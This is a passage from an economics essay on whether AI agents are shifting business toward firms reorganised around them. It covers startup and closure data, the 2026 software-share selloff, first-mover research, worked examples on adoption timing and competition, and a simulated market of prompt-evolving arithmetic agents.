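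The extra output put pressure on code reviewers, as it did at the 718 companies that Chen and Stratton studied. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The rate at which developers later had to undo changes stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but this rate is a coarse measure of quality.

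Other research is less reassuring about quality. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) notes that studies following projects over time have found lasting increases in code complexity and maintenance work. It links smaller losses in quality to teams that keep shared instructions for their AI tools alongside the code. Such instructions take little effort to write and are easy for rivals to copy.

The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That works out at about $19 per pull request, or $10,000 per developer per year. Whether this is a good investment depends on whether the changes bring in customers. He and his colleagues had no figures for the company's sales or profit, and they think its unlimited budget and enthusiasm for AI make its results closer to an upper limit than an average. If its rivals doubled their output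 in the same year, most of the benefit probably went to customers, as it did with cash machines.

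## Is business already moving to companies built around AI agents?

A company can become more productive without taking business from anyone, as one of the two payroll bureaus did when its rival kept its clients. If selection is under way, customers, workers and investors' money should be moving from companies that have not reorganised to companies that have, and the companies they leave should be closing more often than before.

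Much business moves between companies even in quiet times. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, calculate that by 1998, American firms that first hired employees in 1978 or later had 42% of all payroll jobs. These newer firms held more than a quarter of the jobs in 66 of the 84 industries examined, so ordinary turnover probably explains much of the shift. Evidence that AI is sorting companies would therefore be faster turnover, especially in industries where AI can do more of the work.

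### Openings and closures

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) uses employers' unemployment insurance reports to count the workplaces that open and close each quarter.

| Three months to March | New workplaces (share of all) | Workplaces closed for good (share of all) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 260,000 (3.2%) | 220,000 (2.7%) |
| 2022 | 350,000 (3.9%) | 256,000 (2.9%) |
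| 2024 | 326,000 (3.5%) | 281,000 (3.0%) |
| 2025 | 329,000 (3.5%) | 283,000 (3.0%) |
| 2026 | 323,000 (3.4%) | Not yet known |

Workplaces opened at a lower rate in early 2026 than in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Those that opened in early 2026 provided 949,000 jobs, or 0.7% of the private-sector total, the same share as in early 2016.

The Bureau waits three quarters before it counts a closure as permanent, so its latest figure is for April to June 2025. In those months 310,000 workplaces closed, 22,000 fewer than a year earlier. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but a quicker count, which includes temporary closures, runs to March 2026. Closing workplaces cut 1.46 million jobs in the first quarter of 2026, or 1.1% of the total, the same share as a year earlier. Firms with fewer than 50 employees lost a net 67,000 jobs that quarter, while firms with 250 or more added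 255,000.

National totals could hide faster turnover in the industries where AI is most useful. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 industries by how much language models could help with the work done there. Between late 2022 and early 2026, workplaces that opened before ChatGPT lost jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment. That was no faster than between 2019 and 2022, and new workplaces added more jobs than were lost. The loss was 14.7% in industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI than average and 12.5% in industries one standard deviation less exposed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. New workplaces did not add more jobs in the more exposed industries either.

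Computers had left a clearer mark after a similar time. By 1982, industries one standard deviation more exposed to automation had lost about five percentage points more employment at their older firms, relative to 1978. An effect of that size from AI would probably be visible by now, although the two measures of exposure differ. A smaller or slower one would not. In Esposito and Zhang's own model, if AI's efficiency gains take seven years to spread, total hours worked dip by only about a quarter of a percent, which nobody could detect in payroll figures. (Both researchers work at micro1, an AI data company.)

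### New companies

There are more signs of AI among new businesses than among closures. Americans filed 501,609 business applications in October 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release*. But the Bureau expects 27,867 of them, about one in 18, to lead to a business with employees within a year.

Gallacher's *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (2026) compares business applications in 19 sectors between October 2022 and March 2026. Applications rose by 46% in professional services and 38% in the information sector, but by only 7% in construction, and they fell by 10% in transport and warehousing. Applications have generally grown more in sectors with higher AI exposure, and this link has strengthened since May 2024. But they rose by only 7% in finance, the most exposed sector. Across 83 narrower industries, the link appears only with more weight on the larger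 ones. Work in exposed sectors also tends to be easy to do from home, so the pandemic may explain part of the difference.

Most of the new applicants do not seem to plan to hire. Applications that stated a plan to pay wages fell by about 28% in a sector in the middle of Gallacher's index, and his fitted line implies a fall even in finance. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) similarly reports that applications from one-person firms have risen by more than 20% since early 2025, while those from likely employers have stayed about flat. Part of the rise comes from a change in tax policy that pushed people who sell on sites like Etsy and eBay to register as businesses.

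A surge in business applications can still lead to more workplaces and jobs. O'Trakoun (2026), in *Application Accepted*, recalls a colleague's finding that the pandemic surge did. In China, *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) finds that company registrations jumped after ChatGPT's release in places that already had people with AI skills. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, and fewer large firms started there.

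*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) has the best evidence on what the new American companies are like. It measures each industry's exposure to AI by the tasks people actually give Anthropic's model Claude. After ChatGPT's release, highly exposed industries had 20% more startups than less exposed ones, and employment in new firms was 7% higher.

They also found that the exposed startups had about 25% fewer employees each. With 20% more startups and 25% fewer staff in each, there would be 10% fewer jobs, which doesn't fit with a 7% rise. The mismatch is probably because the 25% comes from a commercial database of innovative companies, while the 7% comes from government records that cover new firms of every kind.

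A rise in the number of new firms would count as market selection only if they were taking business from old ones. Bena and colleagues found that a growing share of new firms sell new AI products, which may add to what customers buy without replacing anything. Most of the founders came from companies that were expanding, not from laggards in decline. However, the startups are hiring in occupations where established companies are cutting back, which is one of the shifts that selection would produce.

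Other workers have moved away from companies that were doing well, which is less helpful to the argument. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied startups founded before ChatGPT came out. Those with more exposure to AI cut staff within two quarters, mainly in junior roles, and then became more productive, grew faster and raised money sooner. The workers who lost their jobs were unemployed for longer and moved to lower-paid work that AI affects less. Investors' money did move toward newcomers, because venture capital firms began to make smaller and more frequent investments, and jobs at new firms offset those lost at the older startups.

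### Small teams and large claims

Startups in the main technology centres are getting smaller. Gusto's *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, based on the payroll company's own records, reports that businesses founded in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024 had about 16% fewer employees after a year than those founded in 2023. The drop was around 10% in other large centres such as New York and Seattle, with little change elsewhere. Fortune (2026) describes founders who use AI to avoid hiring, including the pair behind TurboAI.

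Founders with tiny teams often advertise their sales per employee, but this figure overstates what each employee produces when the company buys most of its work from an AI supplier. If 20 people sell $20 million a year, sales are $1 million per employee. If $12 million of that goes to AI developers and cloud providers, the staff account for $8 million, or $400,000 each. Private startups in the United States also don't have to publish accounts, so the figures reported in the press usually come from founders with good news.

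Studies that count every entrant are less encouraging. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, examined more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products and others vote on them. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly because more people launched products alone, but products made by teams still dominate the top ranks. Votes are probably a fair guide to early interest, but they don't measure sales.

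It is too early to judge whether companies built around AI agents will last. Esposito and Zhang found that American firms founded between 1978 and 1993, as a group, kept about 80% of their original jobs after five years. No company founded since ChatGPT's release will be five years old before the end of November 2027, and companies designed around agents from the start are younger still.

### The fall in software shares

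Investors bet heavily on replacement in early 2026. On Friday 30 January Anthropic released plug-ins that let its agent, Claude Cowork, do routine legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis work. The following Tuesday shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). (Thomson Reuters also owns Reuters.) LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, lost 19.7%, and the legal publishers RELX and Wolters Kluwer lost about 14% and 13%. The S&P 500 fell by only 0.84%.

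Shares in software companies fell too, because investors thought their customers might use AI to write their own programs. Traders called it the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", or software that customers rent online. The S&P 500's software and services index lost more than 26% between late January and its low in April. The fall extended beyond the largest companies. An index that weights 153 software companies equally had dropped 23.8% by 10 April, according to 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026), a Chinese industry report.

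By 6 October the software and services index had risen more than 35% from its low to its highest level since November 2025, as Jose (2026) reports in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*. Analysts had raised their forecasts of the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, called the earlier fall a misguided panic.

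Neither the fall nor the recovery proves much about selection, because a small change in expected growth can move a share price a lot. Suppose investors want a 9% return from a company that pays out all its profits, and they expect those profits to grow by 5% a year for ever. They will pay 25 times next year's profit (1 divided by the 4% difference). If they come to expect 4% growth, they will pay only 20 times, and the shares will lose a fifth of their value. Yet after five years, profits would be less than 5% below the old forecast. A fall like Thomson Reuters's may mean that investors expect slightly slower growth rather than a large loss of customers. Because slightly slower growth has so little effect on profits at first, a few good quarters cannot show that investors were wrong.

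The share price also doesn't show who would gain. Investors might expect Thomson Reuters to lose business to startups or to Anthropic, or to keep every customer but charge them less. They were apparently not reacting to slow adoption, since Thomson Reuters expected to spend more than $200 million on generative AI in 2025 and again in 2026, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. The threat was more to its products that automate legal work than to its archive of law. If computers really did cause the market fall of 1973 and 1974, investors have misjudged established companies before.

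### Did the customers leave?

Thomson Reuters's sales rose 10% from a year earlier to $1.83 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Sales of data and software to lawyers, tax advisers and companies, the business investors had feared for, grew by more than 10%, according to *Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an* (2026) by the Austrian news agency APA. The company raised its forecast for the year's sales growth from about 8% to between 8.5% and 9%. Its news agency earned more partly because AI developers paid to train models on its articles. Profit fell from $423 million to $339 million, but adjusted profit per share rose by 13%, according to The Canadian Press' *Thomson Reuters reports Q3 profit down from year ago* (2026).

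Large software suppliers have also added agents to their existing products. 虎嗅网's *2026软件行业K 型分化* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that sales at ServiceNow, whose software manages companies' internal requests, rose by 22% in the first quarter. Yearly subscriptions to Agentforce, the agent product of the sales software company Salesforce, grew by 205%. Anthropic also began to work with the companies it supposedly threatened. FactSet, a financial data company, lost 10.5% of its value on the day of the February fall, and three weeks later Anthropic announced that Claude would connect to FactSet's product.

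So far, suppliers seem to have changed their products before many customers changed supplier. But these figures are not market shares. If a supplier grows by 10% while its market grows by 20%, a 30% share falls to 27.5%, even though its accounts look healthy. Rising sales can also hide departures if the remaining customers pay more. A growth rate of 205% is hard to interpret without knowing the starting amount and how much of the new spending replaced older Salesforce subscriptions.

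Companies that write software to order are the more worrying case. Esposito and Zhang note that employment in computer systems design, the American industry most directly exposed to language models, has fallen since its peak in late 2022. Cowen expected such firms to vanish within "a year or two" if they did not keep pace. But Accenture, one of the largest consultancies, reported strong profits in 2026, and the fall in employment could mean either that firms are closing or that each needs fewer programmers.

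Selland (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It's Not Wrong*, thinks the prediction was early and wrong about what AI would replace first. He expects AI developers to win customers first in personal productivity software, because one person can replace such a program in an afternoon. He expects companies such as Salesforce and Workday, which hold their customers' central records, to lose ground later, one process at a time. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres will be open and companies may find it easier to have AI write their software.

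## Does an early lead last, and when is it better to wait?

So far, customers have been slow to leave companies that have not reorganised around AI agents, which gives those companies time to catch up. Early adopters will replace them only if their lead lasts longer than it takes the slower companies to copy what they did.

Since the 1970s, business researchers have studied whether the first company to sell a new product keeps a "first-mover advantage" over the companies that follow. Their answers apply only partly to the early adoption of AI agents. The first company to sell disposable nappies had something nobody else offered, but a payroll bureau that adopts agents produces the same payslips as before, more cheaply.

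### What can make a lead last

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery reviewed the early research in 1988. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*, they identified three ways a first mover might benefit: staying ahead in technology, taking scarce resources before its rivals do, or winning customers who then stay loyal.

The home insurer could benefit in all three ways. After two years of using agents to pay claims, it has a record of their mistakes and knows which kinds of claim a person should check. It may have hired some of the few engineers who understand both agents and insurance. Customers who get their money the same day have little reason to leave. A large insurer also learns faster, because it handles more claims.

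Economists call improvement through practice "learning by doing". Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) point out in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves* that the gains from practising any one process are probably limited, although in some activities they have been huge. A limit helps latecomers catch up. Suppose a claim initially costs $100 to handle, the cost can never fall below $60, and each year of practice halves the remaining cost above $60. An insurer with a two-year head start will be at $70 when its rival begins at $100. Three years later, their costs are about $61 and $65, so the gap has shrunk from $30 to less than $4 even though the rival has copied nothing. For the early adopter's cost advantage to keep growing, as Sreekanti argues, the limit would have to keep falling for the early adopter but not for its rival.

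Customers can also become tied to a supplier's system. Carr (2003), in *IT Doesn't Matter*, describes how American Hospital Supply, a distributor, let hospitals order electronically from 1976 through terminals connected to its own computer. For several years no other distributor could offer this, and from 1978 to 1983 American Hospital Supply's sales grew by 13% a year and its profits by 18%. Then personal computers, packaged software and shared standards arrived. By the early 1990s the company had merged with another, and its executives saw the old system as "a millstone around their necks".

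A company can stay ahead if it uses a temporary lead in technology to gain more lasting advantages. Carr thinks Walmart and the computer maker Dell did this by becoming large and well known. In 1986 the economist David Teece made a related argument about complementary assets, which are the things a company needs besides an invention to profit from it, such as factories, a sales force or a repair service. When an invention is easy to copy, the owners of these assets tend to get the profits. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner but lost the market to companies such as General Electric, which already had the sales and service staff that hospitals relied on. In insurance, a late adopter with a licence, a known name and a million customers might profit more from agents than the startup that first worked out how to use them.

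### What wears a lead away

Carr argued mainly that computers no longer gave any company an advantage. A company can keep a patented drug to itself, but a railway or an electricity grid is worth far more when everyone shares it. Shared technologies like these favour a few companies only while they are scarce. In about 1900 the largest American maker of nuts and bolts had its factory near Niagara Falls, where one of the first large hydroelectric plants gave it cheap power. It lost that advantage once the grid reached everybody.

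Carr thought good methods spread the same way, because suppliers build them into standard software, and companies that buy it also get a standard way of working. He advised companies to spend less, let impatient rivals pay for experiments, and worry more about breakdowns than about opportunities.

His evidence on spending was weak. The 25 large American companies with the highest returns spent 0.8% of their revenue on computing, compared with 3.7% at the typical company. But when a company's sales grow quickly, the same computers take up a smaller share of its revenue, so success may explain the low figure.

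*Harvard Business Review* printed several replies. John Seely Brown, former chief scientist at Xerox, and the consultant John Hagel argued that the advantage had never come from the machines. They cited research in which McKinsey found a clear link between computer spending and productivity growth in only six of 59 American industries. In each of the six, at least one company had changed how it worked, and competition had forced the others to follow. In retail that company was Walmart, which moved on to new practices as rivals copied its old ones and stayed about 40% more productive than they were.

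Carr also cited Walmart, as an example of a company that waits until others have proved a technology. The two accounts are compatible if Walmart bought proven machines and found new uses for them. On either account, Walmart's lead lasted because it kept changing, which is harder than adopting a technology early once.

Warren McFarlan and Richard Nolan of Harvard Business School objected to comparing computers with railways. Trains became about six times faster over 80 years, while computing became about ten million times more cost-effective in 40, so new opportunities kept appearing. These also help laggards, because a company that missed one can try for the next.

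Later evidence counts partly against Carr. Leading companies became harder to displace after 2000, apparently because of software they built for themselves. AI agents fit his argument better in one respect, because most companies rent them from the same few suppliers. As Carr said of one software company, it is hard to buy an advantage from somebody who sells the same one to your competitors. A Microsoft executive had replied to Carr that he had access to golf clubs but was not Tiger Woods, meaning that companies with the same tools can differ in how well they use them.

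Skill in using agents is scarcer than the agents themselves, but it can still spread to latecomers, as it did in the startup experiment. Employees also take it with them when they leave. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) cites research suggesting that a late entrant can sometimes hire more productive workers than the pioneer did.

### What happened to market pioneers

Golder and Tellis criticised the studies that found an advantage in going first because they left out companies that had failed and relied on managers to say whether their own company had been a pioneer. In one widely used database, 52% of companies called themselves pioneers. People also remember winners as pioneers. 3M's Thermofax came out nine years before Xerox's copier, but many people think Xerox was the first company to sell copying machines.

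The two researchers used articles and books, many written when the products were new. They defined the pioneer as the first company to sell a product, and counted it as a failure if it stopped selling that product under its original brand. The table covers 36 kinds of product and compares pioneers with "early leaders", the companies with the highest sales when the market began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
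|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share in 1990 | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market in 1990 | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years for products introduced since the Second World War. Chux sold disposable nappies in 1950, and Pampers, which came to dominate the market, arrived in 1961. MITS sold a personal computer in 1975, six years before IBM.

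The table makes waiting look better than it was. Golder and Tellis identified pioneers by when they entered and early leaders by how well they were already doing, so the table leaves out companies that waited and then failed. This bias does not affect the figures for pioneers, but those may be too favourable because the study covers only products that caught on.

The study also measured market share, and a pioneer may have made good money before losing its market. But a 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that pioneers were less profitable on average over the long term.

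Pioneers do worst where the technology changes quickly. They failed in 67% of the markets for durable goods, such as video recorders, but in only 28% of the markets for things like soap and soft drinks. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* studied 36 kinds of product and found that pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often where later entrants benefited a lot from better technology. European phone companies that were early with second-generation mobile networks lost their lead in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

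Waiting doesn't help a company that then offers nothing new. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998), in *Late Mover Advantage*, found that innovative latecomers could grow faster than the pioneer and slow its growth, while other latecomers did worse than the pioneer. Lieberman now thinks that first movers do badly on balance. He suggests that very large companies should follow quickly, that small startups have little choice but to go first in at least a niche, and that no company should plan to be late.

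Companies that adopt agents early have it easier in some ways than these pioneers did, since they don't have to persuade anybody that payroll or home insurance is worth buying. But they also don't get the advantage of being the first brand a customer tries.

### When skill with one tool gets in the way of the next

An early adopter's experience may even slow it down later. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, modelled someone who becomes more productive with a technology by using it and learning how best to run it. Each technology limits how productive the user can become, so long-run improvement requires moving to better ones. But the user loses some skill with each move, and loses more with a bigger leap. The expected drop in output may keep the user on the old technology for good.

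Suppose an old technology can produce at most 100 units a day and a new one 120. With the old one, an expert produces 95 units and a beginner 70. Just after switching, the expert would produce 93 units, or 77.5% of the new maximum, and the beginner 78, or 65%. If both care only about tomorrow's output, the expert stays with the old technology and the beginner switches. The beginner then keeps learning and eventually overtakes the expert, who can never produce more than 100.

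A patient expert would accept a small loss now for the chance of 20 or more extra units later, so only people who judge by immediate results fall into the trap. The model also has no competitors, so it can explain why a skilled company might stay put but can't be used to estimate how many customers the company would lose by doing so.

How much skill an early adopter of agents loses probably depends on what it learned. An insurer that wanted an agent to do a day's work in early 2025 would have had to cut the work into short pieces, write software to pass each result to the next step and pay someone to check in between. Today's best agents can attempt the whole day's work, so the software would now be a maintenance burden, and the people who built it might be reluctant to throw it away. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) describes the general problem that early entrants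 may acquire the "wrong" resources.

Other investments should remain useful when the insurer changes models. A collection of past claims with the correct decisions lets it test any new agent in an afternoon. Rules about who may approve a payment and clean records of each policy will be useful with any supplier's agent.

### Adopting now or in two years

To see how these considerations combine, suppose a large insurer can reorganise around agents now, for $10 million a year over two years, and then earn an extra $15 million a year. Or it can wait two years, when better tools and other companies' experience will let it reorganise in one year for $4 million. The last column adds a learning lead, meaning that the early adopter earns $3 million a year more than a latecomer.

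| Year | Adopt now ($ million) | Wait two years ($ million) | Adopt now, with a learning lead ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 2 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 3 | 15 | −4 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| **Total** | **40** | **41** | **52** |

Without a learning lead, the insurer earns the same from the fourth year onward whether it adopts early or waits. Adopting early costs $16 million more and, because earnings start sooner, brings in $15 million more over the first three years, so waiting comes out $1 million ahead. A learning lead worth more than $0.25 million a year makes early adoption better over the six years. That threshold rises to about $1.2 million a year if the insurer counts 10% annual interest on its money.

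The result therefore depends on whether the lead exists and lasts, which depends on how much of the early adopter's experience a latecomer can buy for $4 million. If the latecomer needed two years to get its system working, for the same total cost, it would earn only $26 million, and waiting would be much worse than adopting early. If the early adopter had to spend $3 million a year replacing outdated workarounds, its lead would be worth nothing.

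The table also assumes that agents will certainly work. Suppose there is an even chance that they will earn the insurer nothing. Adopting now with the learning lead brings in $52 million or loses $20 million, an average gain of $16 million. An insurer that waits can see whether agents worked for others and spend the $4 million only if they did, so it gains $41 million or nothing, an average of $20.5 million. Waiting is now better, despite the lead. Economists call the benefit of deciding later, with more information, option value. In this example, the insurer should commit at once only if the chance of success is above about 65%.

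Waiting helps only if the insurer can learn what it needs to know from other companies' results. Those results might show whether agents can read repair quotes, but not whether the insurer's own thirty-year-old computer systems can feed them the right data. The insurer could find that out with a trial. If it could tell after one year that agents would not work and stop there, it would lose $10 million instead of $20 million. Starting now would then be worth $21 million on average, slightly more than waiting, and a cheap trial in one department would be better still.

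*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) lists four benefits of coming late. Latecomers can free-ride on the first mover's investment, wait for uncertainty to clear, enter with newer technology and exploit the first mover's reluctance to change. The insurer that waits gets the first two. It gets the other two only if its rivals have stopped changing, which it can't safely assume of the companies that moved first.

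### Who keeps the gains

In the table, the insurer keeps its extra $15 million a year even after its rivals have adopted agents, but in practice competition may take that money away. Baseball is an extreme case because the number of wins in a season is fixed. According to the newsletter CO/AI, the Boston Red Sox won the 2004 World Series after taking up the statistical methods made famous by *Moneyball*, but the advantage disappeared within five years, once every team used them. The newsletter gives no source for the five-year claim, but the logic is sound, because a method that every team adopts cannot help all of them win more games.

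Companies are in a similar position when customers compare prices. In the example of the two payroll bureaus, each has 100 clients who pay $1,000 a month and cost $900 to serve, but this time the clients are willing to move. Reorganising around agents cuts the cost per client to $600 but adds $1,000 a month in loan repayments. A bureau that reorganises alone can cut its price to $850 and win half of its rival's clients. If both reorganise, they undercut each other until the price is $700.

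| Monthly profit of one bureau | Its rival does not reorganise | Its rival reorganises |
|---|---|---|
| It does not reorganise | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| It reorganises | $36,500 | $9,000 |

Whatever the rival does, a bureau earns more by reorganising, so both do it. Each ends up with $9,000 a month, down from $10,000 before agents existed, and their clients save $300 a month each. A bureau gains only if it moves first, and only until the other catches up. If that takes six months, the early adopter makes an extra $159,000. That is a good reason to hurry, although the gain is a one-off.

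The agents' supplier may also want part of the saving. If only one company sold agents good enough for payroll, it could raise its charge by $200 per client. The bureaus' costs would rise to $800 and their price to $900, and clients would save only $100. The supplier could not raise its charge by more than $300, because above that, clerks would be cheaper than agents. If several suppliers sold equally good agents, competition would hold their charges down and clients would keep most of the saving.

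Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, reach a similar result for law firms, architects and other service companies. In their model anyone can sell unedited AI output, so a firm can charge more than the price of that output only if its own work is better. Suppose the generic version of a job costs $100, all of it in AI fees, and a firm whose work is twice as good charges $200 and pays $60 in fees. If the AI supplier raises its fees by 20%, the generic version costs $120, and the firm charges $240 and pays $72 in fees. The firm still keeps 70% of the price, and its customers pay 20% more for the same work.

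The steam engine and the cash machine mostly benefited customers in the end, while German manufacturers have more recently kept much of the gain from higher productivity as wider margins. AI suppliers can also collect more without raising prices if their customers use agents more, as did the software company that set out to double its programmers' output.

### When the choice depends on what others do

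The payroll bureaus compete for the same clients, but companies also affect each other through what their workers spend. Falk and Tsoukalas, in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), argue that a company that replaces workers keeps all the savings, while other companies lose most of the sales when those workers spend less. Every company therefore has a reason to automate regardless of what the others do, and owners as well as workers end up worse off. An agreement to hold back would fail, because each company would gain by breaking it. They accept that this outcome would require job losses on a scale and at a speed not seen so far.

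In Banerjee and Wang's model, the return to automating depends on how many other firms automate. Every firm in a region already uses AI, and each must choose between keeping its team of specialists and replacing part of it with AI that it pays for by use. A full team does better work, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales, but it has to pay the team even when there is little to do. Firms therefore do better to keep their teams when the market is busy and to automate when it is quiet.

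Suppose each firm has a monthly payroll of $100,000 and can halve it by automating. After paying for AI, a firm keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales with a full team, or 60 cents if it automates. Workers spend half their wages on local services, so if every firm automates, each firm's sales fall from $265,000 to $240,000.

| Monthly profit of one firm | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
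|---|---|---|
| It keeps its team | $112,000 | $92,000 |
| It automates | $109,000 | $94,000 |

In this model, a firm does best to do what the others do, whether that is keeping its team or automating. Either situation can last because no firm gains by changing course alone, but each firm earns $18,000 a month less when all of them have automated. A firm that automated first would earn less than if it had kept its team, so moving early has no advantage. It might still automate if it expected the others to follow, since Banerjee and Wang show that expectations can determine whether a region automates. A modest improvement in AI can also lead the region's firms to automate when all of them would still earn more by keeping their teams.

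In a region where everyone else has automated, a firm that keeps its team earns $2,000 a month less than its neighbours and might eventually close. Its closure would look like market selection in favour of better-run companies, although the neighbours would all have been richer if they had kept their teams too. Winter warned that growth changes the environment, and here job cuts also change it.

The model is theoretical, and the paper does not test it on data. It applies best to firms that depend on local customers, so it has little bearing on a software company that sells worldwide. It also assumes that workers who lose their jobs do not quickly replace all their income. If they found equally well-paid work and kept spending in the same places, local sales would not fall, and the loss from everyone automating at once would disappear.

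## Would companies run mostly by AI agents evolve faster?

Even a company that keeps its lead for years can't easily create others like it. Nelson and Winter compared a company's routines to genes, but routines persist within a company much better than they transfer to another. The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks this is why companies barely evolve. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, he points out that companies differ and the worse ones go bankrupt, but none can replicate itself. If they could, most businesses today would descend from one superb company of fifty years ago.

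### Why companies copy badly

Gwern's explanation is that companies consist of people. A large company that spins off a division may not pass on whatever made it good, and a business it buys tends to keep its own habits. A company may even fail to copy itself from one decade to the next, as its founders leave and its culture fades.

Suppose payroll bureaus spend $900 per client on average and the cheapest fifth spend $800. In each generation, only the cheapest fifth start new bureaus, which replace all the old ones. If the new bureaus copy their founders perfectly, the average cost falls to $800 in one generation. If they pick up only a tenth of the founders' advantage, it falls to $890. If new differences of the same size keep appearing, the average after three generations is $600 with perfect copying and $870 with poor copying.

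Gwern probably overstates the problem. American multinationals apparently brought some of their people-management practices to the British workplaces they bought, and retail chains open many similar shops. But the takeovers took years to show results, and a shop is simpler to copy than a whole company.

Bankruptcy also doesn't show which of a company's millions of decisions caused it. Managers therefore rely on faster signals, such as the number of daily users, which can mislead them. Gwern sees the market as a slow outside check on this fast internal planning. The check works eventually, but a company like Sears can take decades to fail.

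### Dwarkesh Patel's automated firm

In January 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took up Gwern's diagnosis in *What fully automated firms will look like* and asked what would change if every worker and manager were an AI system. The essay assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can, which today's agents cannot. Patel presented it as casual speculation and said he was "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

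A firm that wants a thousand engineers as good as its best one has to find and train them. An AI firm would train one and copy it, along with its judgement and unwritten knowledge. It could also afford much deeper training, because the cost is spread over every copy. If it costs $10 million to turn a general model into an expert on insurance claims, the cost per copy is $1 million with ten copies and $1,000 with ten thousand.

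The firm could also copy whole teams that work well together. Dwarkesh imagines copies of one chief executive replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, so that nobody puts a department's interests ahead of the company's. A central model would learn from everything the copies saw and share it with all of them. A successful firm could then start another firm in a new industry with the same skills and culture. In the payroll example, the new bureaus would inherit the whole advantage instead of a tenth of it.

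He also asks whether one such firm would take over the economy. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because finding and bargaining with someone in the market for every task is costly. If AI makes coordinating work inside a firm much cheaper, firms should grow. Dwarkesh doubts that a single firm would take over, because its internal plans could stop matching what customers want if there were no profits and losses to correct them.

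### What would still set the pace

Perfect copying speeds up selection only if there are differences worth copying. Most companies rent their agents from the same few suppliers, which may make them more alike. If the cheapest payroll bureaus had costs only $10 below the average, perfect copying would lower the average cost by $10 a generation, the same as copying a tenth of a $100 advantage. Companies can still differ in the instructions, data and processes they build around the same model, and these differences may be large.

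It also takes time and customers to find out which version is better. Suppose the home insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and creates 1,000 versions of its claims agent overnight. Each version gets 100 claims. If one version pays 4% of claims wrongly and another 5%, the expected difference is a single claim. Chance alone typically moves each version's error rate by about two percentage points. With only ten versions, each would get 10,000 claims and the insurer could tell them apart much more easily. In both cases, the number of claims limits how fast the insurer learns. Any improvement made this way would be within-company change, which doesn't require a rival to shrink.

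Agents are only part of a company. Perfect copies of a successful insurer's agents would not give a new insurer a licence, capital or customers, and a manufacturer would still need another factory.

Copying may help laggards as much as leaders. If a company's way of working consists of software and written instructions, a departing employee can take it to a rival, or a supplier can sell it to everyone, as the Chinese e-commerce platform did with ready-made AI for its sellers. Dwarkesh responds that intellectual property limits such copying. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, but without theft it could not get Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving behind it. His forecast therefore depends on copying being easy within a company and hard between companies. If it is easy between companies too, good methods will spread quickly and few companies will lose their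 business to a better one.

### A market of arithmetic agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether market rules alone can change how agents behave. The experiment used populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each question.

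Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token, one of the short pieces of text that a model writes in. The researchers removed agents that ran out of money. To replace each one, they picked one of the five most profitable agents and had the model write a variation on its prompt. A third population had no money, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

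| Population | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fined for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charged for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No money, random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

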